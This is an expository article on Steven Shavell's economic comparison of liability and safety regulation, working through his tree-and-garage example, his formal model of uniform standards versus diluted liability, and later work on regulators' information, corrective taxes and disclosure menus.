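# Liability or safety regulation: Shavell's comparison when private parties know more than the regulator

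## Two ways to control accident risks, and Shavell's question

Governments have two main legal tools for controlling the risk of accidents, liability and safety regulation. Liability is a duty to pay for harm, which a court enforces after the harm has happened. Under safety regulation, a public authority sets a safety standard in advance, a level of precaution that people must meet whether or not harm occurs. A factory owner may face a rule about smoke filters, a lawsuit from the neighbours for smoke damage, or both.

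In 1984 Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, published two papers on when society should prefer liability and when it should prefer safety regulation. He argued that liability leaves decisions about precautions to the people who run the activity, who often know its dangers best. But it gives them too little reason to act on that knowledge if they could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. A safety standard binds them regardless of their assets, but it may be too strict or too lax if the regulator knows little about the risk.

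### The tree and the garage

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), the working-paper version of one of the two papers, Shavell gives the example of someone chopping down a backyard tree that hits the neighbour's garage. The person felling the tree is the injurer, the term for any person or firm whose activity may cause harm. Care is the money or effort an injurer spends to make an accident less likely, here by roping the trunk or hiring a professional.

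Numbers from an example in Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) can be applied to the tree to show how much care is worth taking. Suppose the tree would do 100 of damage to the garage, and its owner can choose between three levels of care. Expected harm is the chance of the accident multiplied by the damage. The last three columns show what the owner expects to pay in total, including the cost of care, under different legal rules.

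| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Care plus expected harm | Owner pays: no liability | Owner pays: strict liability | Owner pays: negligence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 6 | 14 | 6 |

Moderate care is first-best because it gives the lowest sum of the cost of care and expected harm, 13. High care would mean fewer damaged garages, but it costs 3 more and reduces expected harm by only 2.

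Without liability, the owner of the tree has no reason to take care, because the owner would bear the cost and the neighbour would get all of the benefit. Even an owner who knows the risk and means no harm may therefore take no care, and the two households together then expect to lose 15 when they could have lost 13.

Strict liability makes injurers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. The owner's expected costs then equal the combined costs of the two households, so moderate care is cheapest for the owner and for the households together. Under the negligence rule, owners pay for harm only if they took less care than the court requires. If the court requires moderate care, an owner who takes it spends 3 and owes nothing, while an owner who takes none expects to pay 15, so moderate care is again the cheapest choice. J. P. Brown first proved in 1973 that both rules lead injurers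 to first-best care. Under strict liability, though, a court needs to know only how much damage the tree did, while under the negligence rule it must also establish how much care the owner took and how much the owner should have taken.

A safety standard can produce the same result. The town could pass a bylaw requiring moderate care of anyone who fells a tree, and the owner would spend the 3. This resembles the negligence rule, since an authority compares what the owner did with what the owner should have done. The difference, as Shavell (2012) explains in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, is that authorities ordinarily check compliance with regulation whether or not harm occurs. A court examines the owner's care only after a garage has been damaged.

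The bylaw can't suit every garden, because the damage a tree could do varies. If the tree could do only 50 of damage, the three totals become 7.5, 8 and 10, and taking no care is best. If it could do 200, they become 30, 23 and 22, and high care is best. A bylaw written for the garage in the table would require too much care from the first owner and too little from the second. Under strict liability, the town doesn't have to adjust for these differences, because each owner can see what the tree might land on and would have to pay for the damage. Shavell doubts that an authority would know much about "this particular tree in my particular backyard".

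### How carefully, and how much

An injurer decides both how carefully to do a risky activity and how much of it to do, which is called the activity level. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguished care from activity level and used the difference to separate strict liability from negligence, two rules that until then had looked equally good.

Shavell's main illustration is driving. Even when drivers take due care, some accidents with pedestrians happen. Under the negligence rule a careful driver owes nothing for them, so the driver weighs only the pleasure or use of a trip against its private cost, and will set off "on a mere whim". With the figures from the tree example, each trip costs the driver 3 in care and leaves pedestrians with expected harm of 10. The driver makes every trip worth more than 3 under the negligence rule, but only those worth more than 13,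 the total cost to driver and pedestrians, under strict liability. A trip worth 5 therefore goes ahead under the negligence rule, and the driver gains 2 while pedestrians lose an expected 10.

The same effect occurs in business through prices. If competing taxi drivers can avoid liability by driving carefully, their fares don't include the expected harm to pedestrians, so people take too many taxi rides. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover that harm and demand falls.

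Safety standards, like the negligence rule, usually fail to control how much of a risky activity people do. In an example from Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a regulator may require a firm to install smoke scrubbers without requiring it to produce less, even though some pollution gets past the best scrubber. A regulator could in principle cap output, and a court could find a driver negligent for driving too often, but the necessary information is hard to get. The court would have to determine how many miles the driver should have driven and how many he or she actually drove. Shavell extends the point to any conduct that outsiders cannot readily observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Strict liability covers all of this conduct because the injurer pays for the resulting harm. This advantage matters most for activities that remain dangerous even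 when people do them properly.

This advantage has limits. Pedestrians choose how far to walk, and they have no reason to walk less if drivers compensate them in full for every accident. The 1980 paper proves that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can get both activity levels right, because drivers and pedestrians would each have to bear the whole loss. Strict liability is the better rule where restraining the injurers' activity matters more than restraining the victims'. The argument also weakens when the victims are the firm's own customers and understand the danger. Diners who know the risk of food poisoning at a restaurant will weigh it along with the price of the meal, whatever the law is.

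A more practical limit is that negligence is the dominant form of liability, as Shavell (2008) notes in *Liability for Accidents*. Courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Someone who prefers liability to a safety standard because it restrains the activity level is arguing for strict liability, so the argument holds only where courts would apply that rule.

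### Where the question came from

Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 about when legal penalties deter, but by Shavell's account the economic study of law was then largely dormant until the 1960s. The early landmark on accidents is *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, an informal analysis that treated accident law as a means of limiting the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One of its best-known ideas is the "least-cost avoider", the party, injurer or victim, who could have avoided the accident at lower cost. The idea fits accidents that either party could have prevented alone, but it fits less well when both should take some care, a situation that economists such as Brown soon modeled.

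Donald Wittman came closer to Shavell's question in a 1977 article on "prior regulation versus post liability". He framed the choice as one between monitoring inputs, such as a driver's speed, and waiting to monitor outputs, meaning the crash and the damage. Which is better depends a good deal on which is cheaper to observe, and Shavell cites Wittman when he turns to administrative costs.

Shavell had written a first version of his analysis by 1979, in an unpublished paper called "Harm as a Prerequisite for Liability", which grew into two published papers. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, sets out the considerations in words. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, turns most of them into a mathematical model. Martin Weitzman had already compared regulation with a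 pollution tax in 1974. A tax is due before anyone knows what damage the pollution will do, whereas a court can look at the harm itself when it awards damages. Shavell argued that when liability replaces the tax, the difficulty becomes whether injurers expect to pay for the harm, rather than the state's ignorance of it.

### Four questions to ask in turn

In the informal paper, Shavell identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is the better tool. A decision-maker can ask about them in the following order.

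1. Who knows more about the risk, the injurers or the regulator? If injurers know more about the danger and about the cost of reducing it, as people felling trees generally do, that favours liability. If the regulator knows more, perhaps because judging the hazard takes medical or ecological expertise, that favours a safety standard.

2. Could the injurers pay for the harm? An owner with assets of 50 whose tree does 100 of damage can pay only 50, so for that owner the totals are again 7.5, 8 and 10, and the cheapest choice is no care. Shavell calls this loss of care, which results when injurers expect to pay less than the harm they cause, dilution of incentives. The further the possible harm exceeds injurers' assets, the stronger the case for a standard.

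3. Would anyone sue them? A rich owner with an even chance of escaping suit faces exactly the same arithmetic as the poor one. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, or it may come to light decades later, or each may lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. All of these favour a standard.

4. Which tool costs less to run? Lawyers and courts have work to do only when harm occurs, while inspectors must check compliance in any case. This favours liability, especially where accidents are rare. If care removed the danger altogether, a liability system that induced such care would cost nothing to administer.

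The answers can conflict. A small chemical firm may understand its plant far better than any inspector but own too little to pay for an explosion. Its knowledge then favours liability, while its limited ability to pay favours a standard. The informal list has no weights for resolving such a conflict. The formal model weighs the first three considerations against each other but leaves out administrative costs.

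### Whether the law already follows them

Shavell also argued that the choices societies have made between liability and regulation are, viewed broadly, "socially rational", in that each tool is the main way of controlling accident risks in the areas where the four determinants favour it.

Ordinary accidents, such as a tree falling on a garage or a person running for a bus and knocking someone over, are left mainly to liability. The people involved know circumstances that no official does. They can usually pay for the damage, particularly if they are insured, and it is clear who caused it. Regulation plays a larger part where these conditions fail. In some regulated areas, the dangers are common knowledge, as with speeding past a school or trucking explosives through a tunnel, or the necessary knowledge is at least easy to obtain, as with the right way to pasteurise milk. Hotel fires and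 dam collapses can cost more than the owners have. Many health and environmental risks are also unlikely to lead to suits, since a patient with lung cancer, for example, may never learn whether the workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes produced it. Shavell thought that firms' advantage in knowledge might often be small in the regulated areas, though he did not claim that regulators know more than firms throughout them.

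Shavell put the claim forward tentatively and said that the fit was very approximate. Interest groups press for the rules that suit them, he noted, citing work by George Stigler, Richard Posner and Sam Peltzman on how regulated industries and others shape regulation. Legislators and judges also seldom set out to compare social costs and benefits. He was not surprised that people complain of onerous regulation in one place and lax regulation in another.

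Even this modest claim is much less well supported than the reasoning behind the four questions. It rests on examples that Shavell chose, and he did not measure how often practice departs from the pattern. Because the four considerations have no fixed weights, one can also find a rationale for many different arrangements after the fact. His favourable view of the law does not extend to how courts choose between liability rules. Courts generally impose strict liability only on activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. In a draft titled *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts* (2018), Shavell accepted the requirement of danger but called the requirement of rarity ill-advised, because it exempts every common activity from strict liability, no matter how dangerous.

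## Comparing a uniform standard with liability in Shavell's model

Shavell built his formal model around the problem with the tree bylaw, which is that one standard has to apply to injurers who differ. He compared the losses this causes with the losses that arise because injurers take less care under liability, so that one can calculate which tool gives society the lower total of expected harm and the cost of care.

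### The set-up

Each injurer chooses how many dollars, x, to spend on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The function p is the same for every injurer, so injurers differ only in h, the harm an accident would cause.

Each injurer knows h, the harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how h is distributed among injurers. For example, the regulator might know that a tenth of injurers could do more than $90,000 of damage, but not which ones.

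For each injurer, society wants the lowest possible value of

x + p(x)h

which is the same sum of care and expected harm as in the tree table. The sum is lowest at the point where one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm:

1 = −p′(x)h

Here p′(x) is the rate at which the chance of an accident changes as care rises. It is negative, so the minus sign turns the right-hand side into a benefit. The solution is first-best care, x*(h). Another dollar of care would prevent more than a dollar of harm below this level and less than a dollar above it. First-best care rises with h, because the same cut in the chance of an accident is worth more when the accident would be worse. Shavell also assumes that the first dollar of care is worth spending even for the least dangerous injurer, so first-best care is never zero.

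### What injurers do under each tool

Take liability first, in its strict form. An injurer who causes an accident pays nothing if no one sues. If the victim does sue, the injurer pays h or, if h is more than the injurer owns, hands over all of his or her assets, y. With a probability of suit q, the expected payment after an accident is q·min(h, y), where min(h, y) means the smaller of the two amounts. The injurer therefore minimises

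x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)

Under liability, an injurer minimizes the same sum as society, but with q·min(h, y) in place of h. Injurers therefore take the care that would be first-best if their accidents did only that much harm. An injurer who could do $100,000 of damage, owns $70,000 and has a 65% chance of being sued will act as though the damage were $45,500.

By Proposition 1, care under liability equals first-best care only when suit is certain and the injurer can pay in full. Otherwise, the diluted incentives described earlier leave care too low. Care still rises with the possible harm, h, because an injurer who could do more damage has more to lose, but it stops rising once h reaches the injurer's assets, y. An injurer with $70,000 loses no more from a $100,000 accident than from a $70,000 one.

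Under regulation, everyone must meet a standard, s, as a condition of carrying on the activity. Without liability, nobody has a reason to do more. The regulator wants the lowest average of s + p(s)h across all injurers. Since s and p(s) are the same for everyone, that average is

s + p(s)E(h)

where E(h) is average harm. The form is familiar by now, and it gives Proposition 2: the best uniform standard, s*, is the care that would be first-best for an injurer of average dangerousness. It makes safer injurers spend too much and lets more dangerous ones spend too little. A regulator who knows how care affects the chance of an accident needs only one further fact to set it, the average harm. Shavell assumes that everyone complies, though he says that imperfect enforcement would not change the analysis in any essential way.

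### When each tool wins

For an injurer whose accident would do exactly the average harm, the standard produces first-best care and diluted liability produces less, so the standard is better. The same holds for injurers close enough to the average. For injurers further from the average, the standard is further from first-best care, and liability may come closer to it despite the dilution.

The standard therefore works better for injurers in a band around the average, and Proposition 3 follows from changes in the width of that band and the share of injurers inside it. If q or y falls, injurers take less care under liability and the band widens. If harms are clustered more tightly around the average, more injurers fall inside it. Regulation is better when either effect is strong enough, while liability is better when injurers vary a good deal and the dilution of incentives is mild.

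To prove the part about dilution, Shavell starts with the case where either the probability of suit, q, or the injurer's assets, y, are zero. Injurers then have nothing to fear from liability and take no care, just as they would under a standard of zero. The regulator could choose zero but does better with a positive standard, so regulation beats liability in this case. As q rises from zero, the total cost under liability falls, while the cost under the standard stays the same. For given assets, there is therefore a single crossover point: the standard is better below that probability of suit, and liability is better above it. The same argument gives a crossover point for assets. A crossover can lie at the end of the range, so for injurers who own almost nothing, the standard may be better even if suit is certain.

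### The example in numbers

Shavell illustrates all this with an accident probability of

p(x) = e^(−0.1x)

With no care an accident is certain, and each additional $6.93 spent on care halves the chance. Harm is equally likely to be any of 91 amounts, from $10,000 to $100,000 in steps of $1,000, with an average of $55,000.

The condition for first-best care becomes 1 = 0.1·e^(−0.1x)·h, which gives

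x*(h) = 10·ln(h/10)

where ln is the natural logarithm. First-best care runs from $69.08 for the least dangerous injurer to $92.10 for the most dangerous. At that level of care the chance of an accident is 10/h, so the remaining expected harm is $10 for everyone.

The uniform standard is 10·ln(5,500), or $86.125, which Shavell gives as $86.12. Every injurer who meets it has a 1-in-5,500 chance of an accident. The least dangerous injurer spends $17.04 too much on care, and the most dangerous spends $5.98 too little. These errors raise the total cost of care and expected harm above the first-best level by $8.87 and $2.20 respectively.

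Shavell then compares the standard with liability at three combinations of assets and probability of suit. The table shows average costs per injurer in dollars, recalculated from his formulas over all 91 levels of harm. The last column shows the number of harm levels at which the standard has a lower total cost than liability. Care and expected harm do not always add up to the total because of rounding.

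| Method of control | Care | Expected harm | Total | Levels of harm at which the standard is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-best care | 84.62 | 10.00 | 94.62 | – |
| Uniform standard | 86.13 | 10.00 | 96.13 | – |
| Liability: assets $80,000, suit 90% | 83.30 | 11.43 | 94.73 | 12 of 91 |
| Liability: assets $70,000, suit 65% | 79.67 | 16.51 | 96.17 | 67 of 91 |
| Liability: assets $60,000, suit 50% | 76.44 | 23.00 | 99.44 | 78 of 91 |

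Most of each total is spending on care that injurers ought to take anyway, so it is more useful to compare each total with the first-best figure. The standard costs $1.51 more than first-best care. Liability in the mildest case costs only 11 cents more than first-best care, and the standard does better in that case only for injurers who would cause between $50,000 and $61,000 of harm. When injurers have assets of $60,000 and an even chance of being sued, liability costs $4.83 more than first-best care, so the standard is much better.

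In the middle case, Shavell's 1983 working paper puts liability ahead, but the recalculation puts the standard ahead by a negligible margin, $96.13 against $96.17. If the probability of suit were 65.5% rather than 65%, the two would be equal. The discrepancy doesn't affect any of the propositions, but it means this case isn't a sound example of liability doing better than the standard.

The comparison also shows why counting injurers can mislead. The standard does better at 67 of the 91 levels of harm, everything from $34,000 upwards, but it barely wins on average because it fits the safest injurers so badly. At $10,000 of harm, the standard costs $8.87 more than first-best care, while liability costs only $1.08 more. At $100,000, the standard costs $2.20 more and liability $4.10 more, so the standard's advantage there is much smaller than its disadvantage at $10,000.

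In this example, liability can do better than the standard even when injurers might escape suit or be unable to pay for all the harm they cause. If injurers could pay for any harm, liability would do better whenever the probability of suit was above about 60%. If their assets were $60,000, the probability would have to exceed about 71%. If suit were certain, assets of just under $40,000 would be enough, even though the average harm is $55,000.

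The result for assets is not specific to the numbers used. Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, proves for a close variant of the model that the crossover level of assets is always below average harm divided by the probability of suit. The fact that some injurers could not pay for the worst accident is therefore not enough to justify replacing liability with a uniform standard.

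The spread of harms matters just as much. Suppose that harm ranged only from $50,000 to $60,000. The average, and so the standard, would be the same as before, but the standard would cost only about two cents more than first-best care, while liability with assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit would cost about six cents more. The standard would then be better in the case where liability had been better by $1.40, even though the injurers' assets and the victims' chances of suing would be the same.

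Shavell's choice of p(x) also favors the uniform standard somewhat. Because care is so effective, an injurer who could do ten times as much harm as another should spend only a third more on preventing it. A uniform standard would be more wasteful in an activity where the right amount of care varied more widely among injurers.

### What the comparison assumes

Shavell needs several simplifying assumptions to get results this clean. Some of them matter a great deal to the numbers.

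Shavell's model assumes strict liability, but he notes that a negligence rule would leave the qualitative results essentially unaltered. That is true of the propositions, but the totals in the example change sharply. Under the negligence rule, an injurer who takes first-best care owes nothing. An injurer who takes less care risks paying damages, and with Shavell's p(x) the expected damages under the cheapest careless choice are always $10. Carelessness therefore saves money only if it cuts spending on care by more than $10, which happens only when q·min(h, y) is less than about 37% of h.

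In the first two cases in the table, q·min(h, y) never falls that low, so everyone takes first-best care and liability costs $94.62, the lowest possible. In the third case, only injurers who could do more than $81,000 of harm take too little care. The average cost is $96.55, which exceeds the standard's by 42 cents instead of $3.32. Negligence is the more common rule in practice, so strict liability may be the less favourable test of what liability can do. But these figures depend on courts setting the required care correctly for every injurer.

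In the model, the court measures the harm correctly and awards damages equal to it. Schmitz objects that this award is too low when some injurers escape suit, and finds it unsatisfactory to base a theory on courts persistently making the same error. If only half of injurers face suit, a court could award double the harm, which would make the expected payment equal to the harm. In general, damages should be h/q, where h is the harm and q is the probability of suit. Schmitz reports that Shavell considered higher damages in a footnote to the published article and expected them not to change the essential nature of the results.

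In the example, damages of h/q would reduce the cost of strict liability to $94.68, $95.56 and $98.11 in the three cases. In the second case, previously a tie, liability would now cost over 50 cents less than the standard. The standard would still be better in the third. With assets of $60,000 and an even chance of suit, an injurer can pay doubled damages only for harms of up to $30,000, and beyond that a larger award adds no deterrence. Raising damages can therefore make up for a low probability of suit only when injurers can afford to pay them.

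Shavell's model assumes the same q and y for everyone. A single damages multiple also works less well when some injurers are much more likely to be sued than others. Rouillon (2008), in *Safety regulation vs. liability with heterogeneous probabilities of suit*, calculates the best damages for such a population and finds that regulation is superior if harm does not vary too much and the probability of suit varies enough.

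Suppose, in Shavell's example, that injurers have ample assets, and that half of them are certain to be sued while the other half have only a one-in-five chance. If the court can't tell the two groups apart, its best option is to award three times the harm. The first group then expects to pay three times what it should and takes too much care, while the second expects to pay 60% of what it should and takes too little. On average, liability costs $2.94 more than first-best care and the standard costs $1.51 more, so regulation does better even though every injurer could pay in full.

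In the model, everyone carries on the activity at a fixed level, whatever the legal rule. This leaves out the advantage of strict liability that Shavell identified in 1980, which could make liability the better choice in a close case.

In the table's middle case, an injurer who could do $100,000 of harm pays $86.13 for care under the standard and leaves others with $18.18 of expected harm. If the activity is worth $90 to the injurer, it goes ahead even though its total cost to society is about $104. Under strict liability the injurer would expect to pay $94.23 in care and damages, and would give the activity up. The standard can also stop a worthwhile activity. For an injurer who could do only $10,000 of harm, an activity worth $82 is worth carrying on because its total cost with first-best care is $79.08, but the injurer would give it up rather than pay $86.13 to meet the standard. Under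 strict liability this injurer would expect to pay $74.77 and would carry on.

The model assumes that injurers are risk neutral, so they treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10,000 as equivalent to losing $10 for certain. Someone who dislikes risk would fear the lawsuit more and might take more care than the model predicts, or might buy insurance, which Shavell says may itself change the incentive to take care.

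Shavell also assumes in the basic model that injurers know their own risks perfectly. He relaxes this assumption in an extension where the regulator knows something injurers do not.

### If the regulator can sort injurers

Regulation is at a disadvantage in Shavell's model mainly because the regulator must set one standard for everyone. Real regulators often have some idea of who is dangerous, since they can see things like how big a plant is or whether it is next to a school.

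Suppose the regulator in the example can tell only whether an injurer would cause more than $55,000 of harm. By Proposition 2, the regulator then sets each class's standard at first-best care for the average harm in that class, which is $80.86 for the safer class and $89.62 for the more dangerous one. Average cost falls from $96.13 to $95.19, which removes more than 60% of the loss caused by the uniform standard. Sorting injurers reduces this loss because harms vary less within each class than in the whole population (Proposition 3).

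With two classes, regulation beats liability in the middle case by almost a dollar. It still loses when injurers have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of suit, where liability costs $94.73. Splitting each class again, to make four, reduces the cost of regulation to $94.80, which is still seven cents more than liability. When dilution is this mild, a regulator needs quite detailed information about individual injurers to do better than a court.

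The regulator could, however, use a different tool for each class. In the middle case, the cost per injurer in the safer class is $90.86 under its own standard and $90.94 under liability, a difference of eight cents. In the more dangerous class, the cost is $99.62 under its own standard and $101.53 under liability, a difference of $1.91. Nearly all the benefit of regulation therefore comes from the injurers whose potential harm is large compared with their assets. If the regulator set a standard only for them and left the rest to liability, the average cost would be $95.23, four cents more than with a standard for each class. A policymaker with few inspectors could reasonably start by regulating only the more dangerous class.

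These figures assume that the sorting is accurate and free. An injurer who should be in the more dangerous class would spend $8.76 less on care by passing for a safer one, so the regulator can't rely on what injurers report. Plant size or location is harder to misreport but may be only loosely related to the harm an accident would do.

Regulators could also vary the standard with injurers' wealth. Schmitz considers rich and poor injurers who pose the same range of risks. He shows that if the standard could depend on wealth, the best policy would be to make the poor meet a standard and leave the rich subject only to liability. He adds that such a rule might be unacceptable because it arguably violates the equal protection clause of the US Constitution. If the same standard must apply to rich and poor, the case for using a standard and liability together becomes stronger.

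## Judging who knows more about the risk

In Shavell's basic model, the only thing injurers know that the regulator doesn't is how much harm each of them could do. Outside the model, first-best care also depends on how likely an accident is and what precautions cost, and whether an activity should go ahead at all depends on its value. A firm may know more than an agency about some of these and less about others, so it helps to compare their knowledge of each one separately.

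### Four things to know

The size of the harm depends largely on what is nearby. In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, Shavell (2010) notes that a crane is more dangerous near other buildings and passers-by, and that an oil tanker can do more damage off a coast that relies on fishing and tourism. The operator learns most of this in the course of the work, while an agency would have to collect the information site by site and keep it up to date.

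Firms also tend to know more about the cost of precautions, such as how much production they would lose by stopping a machine for repairs. An agency often has to get these figures from the firms, which would prefer a laxer standard. Usually only the injurer knows the value of the activity. Nobody else needs to know it under strict liability, but a regulator who wants to cap output would.

An agency is most likely to know more about the likelihood of harm, especially when the harm is rare or slow to appear. Suppose that 1% of workers develop a certain cancer anyway and that exposure to a solvent raises this to 2%. A plant with 50 workers would then have one case on average instead of half a case, a difference too small to notice. An agency with records from 200 such plants would see about 200 cases instead of 100. For some new technologies, nobody has such records yet.

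A useful first test is whether a fact varies from site to site or is the same everywhere. Firms usually know more about facts that vary, while an agency can learn a common fact once and apply it to every firm. This is only a presumption, since a large chemical company may know more toxicology than its regulator.

Private knowledge is also a weaker argument for liability when two parties each hold part of it. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, consider accidents that either of two parties could prevent, such as a collision between two barges. Each crew knows its own cost of changing course but not the other's. If a court will place the loss on whichever crew could have avoided it more cheaply, neither can tell in advance which crew that is. A crew that turns bears the whole cost of turning but protects both crews from liability, so both take too little care. A fine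 for breaking a rule of conduct works better, because each crew pays for its own breach whether or not the barges collide. They acknowledge that they are describing an ideal regulator, and they show that a liability rule could also work if a party who takes care could claim a contribution to the cost from the other.

### When the regulator knows something injurers don't

Shavell extends the model to cases where each side knows something the other doesn't. Harm now has two parts:

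h = h1 + h2

The first part, h1, depends on the injurer's own circumstances, and only the injurer knows it. Only the regulator knows the second part, h2, which is the same for every injurer. For a factory, h1 might reflect how many people live nearby and h2 how toxic a common solvent is. Each side knows the probability of each possible value of the other's part, but not the actual value. Shavell also assumes that the regulator doesn't tell injurers h2, reasoning that such information can be too complex or technical to convey easily.

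Under liability, injurers therefore act on what they expect h2 to be. Their care is

x*(q·E[min(h1 + h2, y)])

where E is the average over the values of h2 that they think possible. If they underestimate h2, they take too little care even when they are certain to face suit and can pay, and dilution of incentives widens the gap. If they overestimate it, the mistake offsets some of the dilution. The regulator's best uniform standard is x*(E(h1) + h2), which rises with h2 but still ignores the differences in h1.

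In Shavell's example, h1 is equally likely to be any thousand-dollar amount from $0 to $90,000, and h2 is equally likely to be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. Injurers have assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued. When regulation is used alone, the best standards are $84.12, $86.12 and $87.80. Shavell reports that liability alone does better than these standards.

The table shows the size of the difference, using average total costs per injurer recalculated from Shavell's formulas. It adds a fourth case, in which h2 is $30,000 but injurers still believe it is one of the three lower values. The last column shows what liability would cost if the regulator could tell injurers the true value.

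| True h2 | Best standard | Total cost: standard | Total cost: liability, injurers not told | Total cost: liability, injurers told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $84.12 | $94.12 | $91.81 | $90.47 |
| $10,000 | $86.12 | $96.13 | $94.73 | $94.73 |
| $20,000 | $87.80 | $97.80 | $97.66 | $97.02 |
| $30,000 | $89.23 | $99.23 | $100.58 | $98.87 |

At $20,000, liability is better by only 14 cents. The standard becomes better at about $21,000, and by $30,000 its advantage is $1.35. If injurers could pay in full and were certain to face suit, the standard would become better at about $25,000. Underestimation of risk can therefore justify a standard even when liability is not diluted.

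But the last column weakens the case for a standard. At $30,000, telling injurers the truth makes liability cheaper than the standard again, because they can combine the regulator's fact with what they know about their own sites. A regulator who can make injurers understand such a fact may do better to publish it than to set a standard. A chemical company with its own toxicologists could probably use an agency's findings, but someone stripping paint in a garage may never read them.

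### Why liability needs less information than a tax

A government could also make injurers pay in advance, through a corrective tax equal to the harm it expects them to cause. Shavell says that neither taxes nor regulation has a natural advantage in Weitzman's 1974 comparison of the two for pollution, because an authority that doesn't know the damage can set either of them wrongly. Liability avoids much of this difficulty because a court measures damage that has already happened. A tax on tanker voyages would have to reflect the chance of a spill as well as the damage, but a court doesn't need to estimate that chance, since owners whose ships spill more often will pay more often.

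Shavell models a tax that depends only on how much of the activity an injurer does, because including everything that makes one tanker more dangerous than another would be impractical. The best such tax equals the average expected harm. Suppose half of tanker owners cause expected harm of 20 per voyage and the other half 60. Suppose also that each extra voyage in a year is worth 1 less to an owner than the one before. With a tax of 40, the safer owners make 20 voyages too few and the more dangerous owners make 20 too many, and either error costs society 200 per owner.

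Under strict liability with an even chance of suit, the owners expect to pay 10 and 30 per voyage. They make 10 and 30 voyages too many, at an average cost of 250, so the tax is better. If the chance of suit is 60%, the average cost falls to 160 and liability is better. The two do equally well when the chance is about 55%. If the two groups caused expected harm of 35 and 45 instead, a single tax would suit both fairly well, and liability would be better only if the chance of suit were above about 88%.

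The tax in this model also gives owners no reason to train the crew, hire a pilot boat or install sonar, since they owe the same amount either way. Shavell conjectures that a tax may still be better for pollution of the air or large bodies of water, because a unit of pollutant may do much the same harm whoever releases it and victims struggle to prove where it came from. For most other accidents he expects liability to be better. In *The Corrective Tax Versus Liability* (2010), he suggests that these differences help explain why governments have used such taxes mainly for pollution.

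A tax can also reach firms that could never pay for an accident. If a firm has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $50 million of harm, the tax is only $50,000.

### When courts measure harm badly

Liability's advantage over a tax depends on courts measuring harm reasonably well. Random errors matter little if they average out, because a risk-neutral injurer responds to the expected payment. They matter more when the injurer's assets are limited. If a court is equally likely to value $100,000 of harm at $50,000 or $150,000, an injurer with assets of $100,000 expects to pay only $75,000.

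Courts may also consistently undervalue harm, perhaps by leaving out damage to wildlife that has no market price. This reduces care in the same way as a lower probability of suit. In the basic example from the previous section, where injurers have ample assets and are certain to be sued, liability still does better than the uniform standard if courts consistently award between about 60% and 180% of the true harm. The regulator also needs a value for the wildlife to set the standard, and may have no better idea of it than the courts.

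Courts' ability to tell large harms from small ones matters more. If they awarded the average of $55,000 in every case, every injurer would spend $86.12 on care, as under the uniform standard. Liability would lose its informational advantage, and any dilution would make it worse than the standard. Average awards do less harm where injurers can't foresee the size of the loss. For example, a driver rarely knows whether a collision would injure a surgeon or a student.

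### Getting firms to reveal what they know

A regulator could try to find out what firms know about the risk. In the basic example, learning every injurer's potential harm would save at most the $1.51 per injurer that the uniform standard wastes, and only 11 cents in the case where liability already works well. Inspection costs money, so it makes most sense where sites differ greatly and liability works badly.

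A duty to disclose costs less than inspection, but dangerous firms would again gain by claiming to be safer than they are. If the regulator set a separate standard for each injurer, one who could cause $100,000 of harm would save about $23 on care by reporting only $10,000.

An accident may reveal that a firm lied to the regulator about how much harm it could do. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2004), in *On the optimal use of ex ante regulation and ex post liability*, use this to improve on Shavell's comparison. In their model, only the firm knows the potential harm beforehand, but a judge may discover it after an accident. They show that the regulator can reach the social optimum by letting the firm choose from a menu of contracts that combine standards with rewards and penalties.

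Shavell's numbers can illustrate such a menu. A firm may declare that it could do $100,000 of harm and spend $92.10 on care, or declare $10,000 and spend $69.08. If it chooses the lower declaration and an accident proves it false, the firm pays a $25,000 fine. With $69.08 of care, the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000, so a dangerous firm that lies saves about $23 on care but expects to pay $25 in fines. It is therefore better off telling the truth. A safe firm never pays the fine. Both types of firm take first-best care, even though the regulator could not tell them apart beforehand.

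The fine is only a quarter of the harm the dangerous firm could do, so this menu can work for some firms that couldn't pay full damages. But it depends on the judge discovering the harm after an accident. If that happened only half the time, the fine would have to exceed $46,000, and a firm with $40,000 in assets would still gain by lying.

The regulator must also be able to verify care. Hiriart and colleagues find that the regulator otherwise can't avoid the inefficiency that hidden care creates. An inspector can check that a plant has a relief valve, but can't easily tell whether the night shift stays alert.

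Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2009), in *The Regulator and the Judge*, consider the case where a firm's care and wealth are both hard to observe. They find that authorities should spend more on checking the firm's care than its wealth before an accident, and should investigate only its wealth afterwards.

### What private information still costs

Even the best menu can be expensive when a firm has private information that an accident wouldn't reveal. In *Environmental Risk Regulation and Liability under Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, Hiriart and Martimort (2004) work out the best combination of prices, output and fines for a seller whose production cost and care are both hidden from the regulator.

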